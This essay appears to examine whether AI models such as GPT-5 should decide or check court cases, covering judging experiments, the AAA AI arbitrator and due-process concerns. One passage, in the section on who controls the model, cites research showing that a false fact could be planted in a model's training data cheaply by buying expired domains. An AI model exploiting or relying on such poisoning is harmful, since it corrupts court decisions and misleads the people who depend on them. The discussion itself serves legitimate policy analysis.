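Judges who don't disclose why they departed from the law can hide bad reasons as well as good ones. A judge who avoided the cap because Parker was charming could write the same opinion as one who thought caps unjust. Open departures are therefore more defensible than hidden ones, because other people can check the reasons for them.

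Posner and Saran seem to share this worry when the judge is a machine. They write that an AI that truly judged as humans do would decide like a realist while giving formalist reasons, and they find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting that. They do not explain why the same practice is more acceptable in a person. In the GPT-5 article, they mention that politicians and voters can influence human judges through appointments. That gives the public some control over who becomes a judge, but it doesn't show why a judge decided a particular case.

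Judges also have options besides silently avoiding the law or silently obeying it. Two judges in the Wyoming half of the experiment invoked the public policy exception, which put a legal ground on the record for an appeals court to review. Norton told Rapoport that if binding law compels a bad result, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider its approach. She also warns lawyers when a ruling may go badly for them and suggests that they settle.

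Norton's approach keeps most of the benefits of strictness and lets her tell people with more authority that a rule needs attention. But it does little for the litigant in front of her, who still loses. A language model could presumably do the same if someone asked it to flag unjust results, but Posner and Saran asked GPT-5 only for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

### Would law students make better judges?

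Many readers of the first study thought GPT-4o was a better judge than the humans. Posner and Saran reply that GPT-4o's resemblance to the law students "decisively" contradicts this, because hardly anyone would choose a student over an experienced judge.

The argument shows that following the law more often is not enough to make someone a better judge. The students followed the precedent more often than the judges did, but most people would still rather have the judges. People must therefore value something that this comparison leaves out.

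But the argument doesn't show that departing from the law is part of what makes the professionals better. A learner driver may keep to the speed limit more carefully than a taxi driver with 20 years' experience, but most passengers would feel safer with the taxi driver, who is probably better at anticipating other traffic and handling ice. The taxi driver can be better because of those skills, without speeding being one of them.

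Judges learn from experience how to assess witnesses, run a trial and recognise when a lawyer is hiding a weak point. Much of that was irrelevant to the war crimes appeal, which consisted of documents about a narrow legal question. Students spend their days reading precedents and sitting exams on them, so they might really have been better at that one task, even though they would struggle to run a courtroom.

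Experience can also teach bad habits. A judge who has decided thousands of cases may rely on a quick impression of who deserves to win, and sound judgment is the ability to tell whether that impression is wise or merely familiar. The experiment compared people with different amounts of experience, but it had no independent measure of whose decisions were wiser. Posner and Saran acknowledge that we may never be able to know whether GPT-4o or the judges decided better, which is in tension with their claim that the students' results are decisive.

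GPT-4o also resembled the students only in part. The students often discussed policy in their explanations but GPT-4o never did, so someone could object to the model's narrow reasoning without objecting to the students'. The argument is also hard to apply to GPT-5, because Posner and Saran had no student results for the accident case.

### Cases that existing law does not settle

Strictness offers little guidance when the law has no answer to follow. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), Eric Alston and William Lehr identify three sources of such cases:

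- Novelty, when social or technological change creates a situation that the law's makers did not anticipate. A statute might make "the driver" liable for a crash, and then a car with no driver hits someone.
- Imprecision, when everyone agrees on the facts but the legal standard does not determine which side of the line they fall on. Two judges may know exactly how fast a cyclist was going and disagree about whether it was reasonable.
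- Incommensurability, when a judge has to weigh interests that have no common measure, such as a crowd's freedom to protest and a neighbourhood's safety.

Alston and Lehr argue that an algorithm can decide a case only if someone has already set the values for weighing the evidence, and that in a hard case, setting those values is the court's job. They would let AI help with routine matters and reduce bias more broadly, but leave the final judgment in hard cases to people. They say advances in AI will not change this.

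One reply is that human judges also have values. Upbringing and career shape how a judge weighs protest against safety, much as training shapes a model's answer. Katz and Zamir's experiments also count against the idea that a model needs a legal rule, since models set the rules aside when told to do justice. Alston and Lehr say they answer the objection that AI may develop "something value-like" through training, but if a model can weigh values at all, it is harder to argue that only people can.

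The legal futurist Richard Susskind is sceptical of a similar argument about lawyers. Rose (2026) reports in *Susskind* that he thinks lawyers are wrong to believe that the need for human judgement will stop AI from taking over most of their role. But this is a prediction about who will do the work, and Alston and Lehr are also concerned with who ought to have the power.

Their argument about power is the more convincing part. They write that in hard cases, AI moves political choices from the courtroom to the people who design and govern the system, rather than taking politics out of judging. Even a model that weighed protest against safety very well would raise this problem, because its developer would have influenced the results of thousands of cases at once. McCallum's remark about the perspectives "we choose" to give an AI has the same implication. The public can at least see who appointed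 a human judge.

Judges have to decide cases even where the law has gaps, and they can't do that just by following the law. A formalist might answer that legislatures should fill the gaps. In the long run they often can, but a court can't tell a person hit by a driverless car to wait for a new statute.

### Does judging need human virtues?

Nathalie Smuha objects to a purely legalistic ideal of judging, even where the law is clear. Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026) describes her own ideal, which builds on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea of "poetic justice". Her ideal judge has legal knowledge, but also virtues that she considers inherently human. Such a judge recognises each party's individuality and dignity, uses emotion to understand the case more fully, and exercises imagination.

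In Parker's case, imagination might help a judge understand what $200,000 for the lost enjoyment of life is meant to compensate. But Smuha's ideal covers all the parties, so the judge would also have to imagine what a debt of several hundred thousand dollars would do to Rodgers. This is more demanding than sympathizing with whoever seems nicer, and it might lead a judge to apply the law more carefully without departing from it.

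The war crimes appeal shows the danger of relying on emotion. If the judges' feelings about the two generals influenced their votes, those feelings drew their attention from the disputed point of law to the defendants' later lives. A formalist would say that a judge who cannot separate a defendant's later life from the legal question should distrust the feeling.

Smuha argues that generative AI, which can mimic some human qualities, could strengthen judges' "poetic" capabilities if courts deployed it responsibly. She says it could also undermine them, and that the overall effect can't be determined in general because so much depends on how a system is designed and used. She suggests, among other things, a "frictional" approach to designing and using these systems.

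People who prefer human judges may also care less about empathy than one would expect. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments in which ordinary people saw human judges as fairer than AI ones. This seemed to depend more on how accurate and thorough they thought the judges were than on whether they doubted that a party could speak or that the judge understood the party's perspective. Offering a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret each narrowed the gap.

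This weakens the claim that litigants object to AI mainly because it can't understand them. It also suggests that evidence of accuracy, such as GPT-5's score, might change some people's minds. But Smuha's argument is about what good judging requires, and a survey of what seems fair can't refute it, because a litigant may feel fairly treated by a judge who has missed something important about them.

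Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, thinks people do sense something important that they can't explain. His reply to McCallum, *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026), argues that human judgement responds to countless variations between cases, even when we can't name them. This is plausible, since a doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell before finding the cause. But the doctor can then order a blood test, whereas a judge who can't turn a feeling about a case into a reason leaves the losing party with nothing to answer and an appeals court with nothing to review.

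## What does the result mean for the use of AI in courts and arbitration?

The result supports using a model like GPT-5 to check a judge's answer to a routine legal question. It gives little support for letting a model decide cases, because most cases involve work that the accident experiment left out. Some objections to AI judges would apply even if the models never made a mistake.

### Which parts of a judge's job does this resemble?

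GPT-5 had to answer one legal question, with the facts settled and both sides' arguments in the file. Judges also face questions like this, such as whether someone sued too late when both sides agree on the dates, or which state's law governs a contract when both agree on where they signed it. Many appeals are similar, since appeals courts usually accept the facts the trial court found.

Trial judges often have to decide the facts themselves. If Rodgers had said that a deer ran into the road and Parker had said that he was looking at his phone, someone would have had to decide whom to believe. Paar (2026) argues that AI lacks the social skills for this. Paar also thinks that AI falls short at applying the law and justifying decisions, and that these are differences in kind between human and machine intelligence. GPT-5's score counts against the claim about applying the law, at least for a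 question as well-defined as Parker's. It doesn't bear on the claim about fact-finding, because nobody testified.

Judges also manage cases by setting deadlines, deciding which emails a company must hand over, and noticing when a lawyer is stalling. The experiment didn't test this work. It also didn't test novel legal questions, which have no settled answer, so a law-following rate can't be measured on them.

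### How federal judges use AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey emailed to 502 randomly selected federal judges in December 2025. Of the 112 who replied, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. The judges used tools designed for lawyers, such as Westlaw's research assistant, more than general chatbots.

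More than three-quarters of the selected judges did not reply. If none of the non-respondents had ever used AI at work, the share of AI users in the whole sample would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. The true share is probably much closer to the 62% among those who replied than to either extreme, but judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by document review at 15.5%. The accident case required no research, so GPT-5's perfect score is no evidence of how well it does legal research.

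About a third of the judges allow their staff to use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and a quarter have no official policy. The federal judiciary's interim guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog.

### Judge Newsom's trampoline

The best-known judicial use of a chatbot is still Kevin Newsom's in a 2024 insurance dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Newsom told a Harvard Law School panel that he had first looked in dictionaries, which did not settle the question. He and his law clerk, Alana Frederick, then tried ChatGPT, at first mostly for fun.

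Newsom described this in a concurring opinion, which a judge writes separately while agreeing with the court's result. In the passage that Kieffaber (2026) quotes, he tentatively asked readers to "consider—consider" whether LLMs "might—might" help judges interpret legal texts. He found ChatGPT's answer helpful, but the outcome of the case did not depend on the meaning of "landscaping".

At Harvard, Newsom said that judges should not ask a chatbot for the answer to the case itself, partly because of what he called the "ick factor". Carissa Chen, a graduate student on the same panel, gave an empirical reason. She had asked 16 commercial models 100 questions about the meaning of legal texts, in more than 800,000 queries, and found their answers inconsistent. Adding an irrelevant remark that red is the best colour could change a model's answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable.

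In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford says it is a mistake to treat a chatbot as a "lookup engine for American English", because that ignores how companies train and tune their models. His objection applies less to the accident case, where GPT-5 could find the relevant law in the file.

### Opinions written with AI

Some judges' chambers have gone further than Newsom and used AI in writing their decisions. By 4 December 2026, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig had written about "the rise of AI written judicial opinions". The title of his post, *Against AI-Shaming v2: Welcome Judges!* (2026), suggests he doesn't think judges should be ashamed of using AI this way.

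The known failures of AI in courts have been embarrassing. ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports that in 2025 Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, both federal judges, told a senator that their staff's use of AI had led to opinions containing false information. A year later, an appeals court vacated Wingate's injunction against a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes and ordered the case reassigned. Robinson's (2026) *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* reports that Wingate's orders had also cited invented quotations and a nonexistent case.

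Because the accident study required no research, it provides little evidence about this risk. The two judges' letters also show that a human name on an opinion doesn't guarantee that a human has checked it.

### The AI arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker, rather than a court, decide their dispute. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large non-profit provider, launched what it calls an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025. According to its announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the system will at first handle only construction disputes between two parties with no live witnesses. The AAA trained it on arbitrators' past decisions in construction cases and on expert-labelled examples, and plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims.

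The AAA describes the process in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*:

1. Both sides agree to use the system and submit their claims and evidence.
2. They confirm that it has summarised their submissions accurately.
3. The system analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with citations to the record.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and issues the final award.

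In early tests, the AAA says, this made cases 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper.

These disputes are closer to the accident experiment than a trial is, but the parties can still disagree about facts. Suppose a roofer seeks payment of a bill and the owner says the roof leaks. Nobody testifies, but someone has to decide from photographs and emails whether the roofer did the job properly. GPT-5's score doesn't show that a model can make that decision.

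The AAA insists that the human arbitrator makes the decision. But the parties never see the system's draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed. People tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (automation bias), and a busy arbitrator might approve a plausible draft without much thought. A Canadian court has already set aside an arbitral award because of overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect such overreliance without obvious signs like invented citations.

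The AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the proposed outcome. A low rate might mean that the drafts were good or that the arbitrators were not reading closely. To find out which, the AAA could give arbitrators practice cases with drafts that contain deliberate errors and count how many errors they catch.

### Posner's three obstacles

In his April 2026 lecture, Posner named three obstacles to replacing human judges with AI, as the University of Chicago Law School reports.

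Models can't reliably explain their own decisions, though the war crimes appeal suggests that judges can't always do so either. With a model, researchers can at least rerun a case with one fact changed and see whether the decision changes. Tests like this showed that GPT-5 chose the same law whichever party was more likeable. But they detect only the influences that researchers think to test.

Accuracy would make this obstacle less serious if people could check each answer, as they can check a calculator's sum. A close legal case has no such check, so the losing party needs to know the real reasons for the decision so that it can challenge them.

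Posner's next obstacle is that judges work within institutions. Courts belong to hierarchies, deal with courts elsewhere, and respond to political and social pressure. Suppose every trial court used the same model to answer a new question about data privacy. The courts would probably all agree, and higher courts would lose the disagreements that help them see where a legal doctrine works badly. Even a model that applied existing law perfectly would create this problem, and the public would not have the influence over it that it has over judges through appointments. The obstacle is much weaker if a judge only consults the model, because the judge remains part of the institution.

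The last obstacle is that models learn from the reasons judges publish, which differ from their real reasons. Following the law more accurately would not close this gap and might widen it. How much that matters depends on whether the unstated reasons should keep influencing decisions. Someone who wants judges to follow the letter of the law may not see the gap as an obstacle.

For very close cases, Posner would still prefer "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Using one model for these cases also poses a practical problem, because a model with a slight leaning could decide thousands of them in the same direction, whereas coin flips would split them about evenly.

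### Legitimacy and due process

*Generative Misinterpretation*, by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, argues that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, whether to interpret a phrase or to decide a whole case. Small changes to the prompt or the model can reverse the model's answer (the "reliability gap"), and even a consistent method may measure the wrong thing (the "epistemic gap"). The paper compares the second problem to surveying people who eat breakfast cereal to find the temperature of the sun, which would measure only what those people believe, however careful the survey.

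For Parker's case, the accident study partly closes both gaps. GPT-5 gave the same answers with a different opening instruction, and Klerman and Spamann had fixed the designated answers years earlier, though a court deciding a real case has no designated answers to check against.

Grimmelmann and colleagues also make an argument about legitimacy. People generally accept a judge's opinion because they think the judge worked from the legal sources to a conclusion. An LLM can write an equally persuasive opinion without that work, so good legal prose no longer shows that anyone has done it. In the accident case, for example, GPT-4o wrote legal reasons for its wrong answers too.

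Law clerks already draft many opinions for judges to sign, which a defender of AI could cite in its favor. But a judge can ask a clerk how they reached a conclusion and expect a meaningful answer. Grimmelmann and colleagues think supporters of LLMs still have to show that the method is rational enough to justify a court's authority, though they do not claim that only humans can judge. They compare this task with how surveys became accepted evidence in trademark cases.

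Todd Smith, John Howard and Ralph Edezhath connect due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, to the technical and theoretical limits of current and future AI tools, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith, Howard & Edezhath on Charting the Gulf Between Artificial Intelligence and Judging* (2026). They propose a way to identify the parts of a court's work where high-performing models would not violate due process, which implies that even high-performing models could violate it in other parts.

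For example, a court could probably let a model check the arithmetic in Parker's award. But if a model supplied a new argument for Kansas law after the hearing, and the judge adopted it without telling anyone, Parker would lose $500,000 because of an argument her lawyer never had a chance to answer, even if it was correct.

### Who controls the model?

A judge should have no personal stake in a case. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* gives the example of a judge who owns stock in a company being sued. The same worry applies to a model if its developer is a party to the case.

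A judge could easily end up consulting an AI model built by one of the parties. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois, according to NPR's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Nippon Life says a woman brought frivolous legal actions against it after getting bad legal advice from ChatGPT, and it accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. OpenAI says the complaint has no merit. If the judge asked GPT-5 for a second opinion, ordinary choices in training might affect GPT-5's answers about the liability of AI companies, even if OpenAI had not rigged anything. Nippon Life would have no practical way to check.

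The government poses a similar problem because it is a party to every federal prosecution and to many tax and immigration disputes, and it also regulates AI companies and buys their products. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might hesitate to supply a model that often rules against the government. Courts could run their own model instead, but they would have to protect it from the other branches of government.

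Outsiders, including litigants with a lot at stake, may also have some influence over a model. At Harvard, Chen cited research by Google scientists suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60 by buying expired web domains.

Courts could reduce these risks by keeping a fixed version of each model, recording every query, and never using a model made by a party to the case. In the accident study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answers as GPT-5, so excluding OpenAI's model would not have changed the answers. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

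### A second opinion

The accident study provides a reasonable case for using a model to check judges' decisions. Suppose each of the 61 judges had reached a provisional decision and then seen GPT-5's answer. The answer would have differed from the decisions of 29 judges. Between 14 and 17 of those judges had made a clear error, so about half of the differences would have alerted a judge to one. The rest would have prompted the judge to reconsider a more debatable decision.

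The choice of model matters a great deal. GPT-4.1 got every Wyoming run wrong, so using it to check the Wyoming judges' decisions would have produced answers that contradicted all ten judges who followed the rule and supported the three who didn't.

When a judge consults the model also matters, because a judge who sees its answer before deciding may look for reasons to agree with it. Deciding first gives the judge an independent view to compare with the model's answer.

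### What a court should test first

Before relying on such a check, a court would need to test the model on many different cases of the kind the model would handle. The cases should be too recent to be in the model's training data, and several experts should agree on the answers in advance. If the model made no errors in 300 such cases, the court could be fairly confident that the model's error rate was below about 1%.

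The court should also change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the briefs or how well each side's lawyer writes. It should include cases with missing or disputed facts to see whether the model responds that it can't answer.

Because a judge would be using the model, a test should measure how judges decide cases with it, as well as how the model performs alone. A court could randomly assign judges to decide cases without AI, to see the model's answer at the start, or to see it after reaching a provisional decision. Some of the model's answers should be deliberately wrong, to measure how often judges accept bad advice. The judges should have their usual time and clerks, which Posner and Saran acknowledge the judges in the accident experiment did not have.

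Finally, the court would have to repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model. Chen warns that the same commercial product might answer the same question differently within a few months, so the court couldn't assume that a good result for one version applied to the next.
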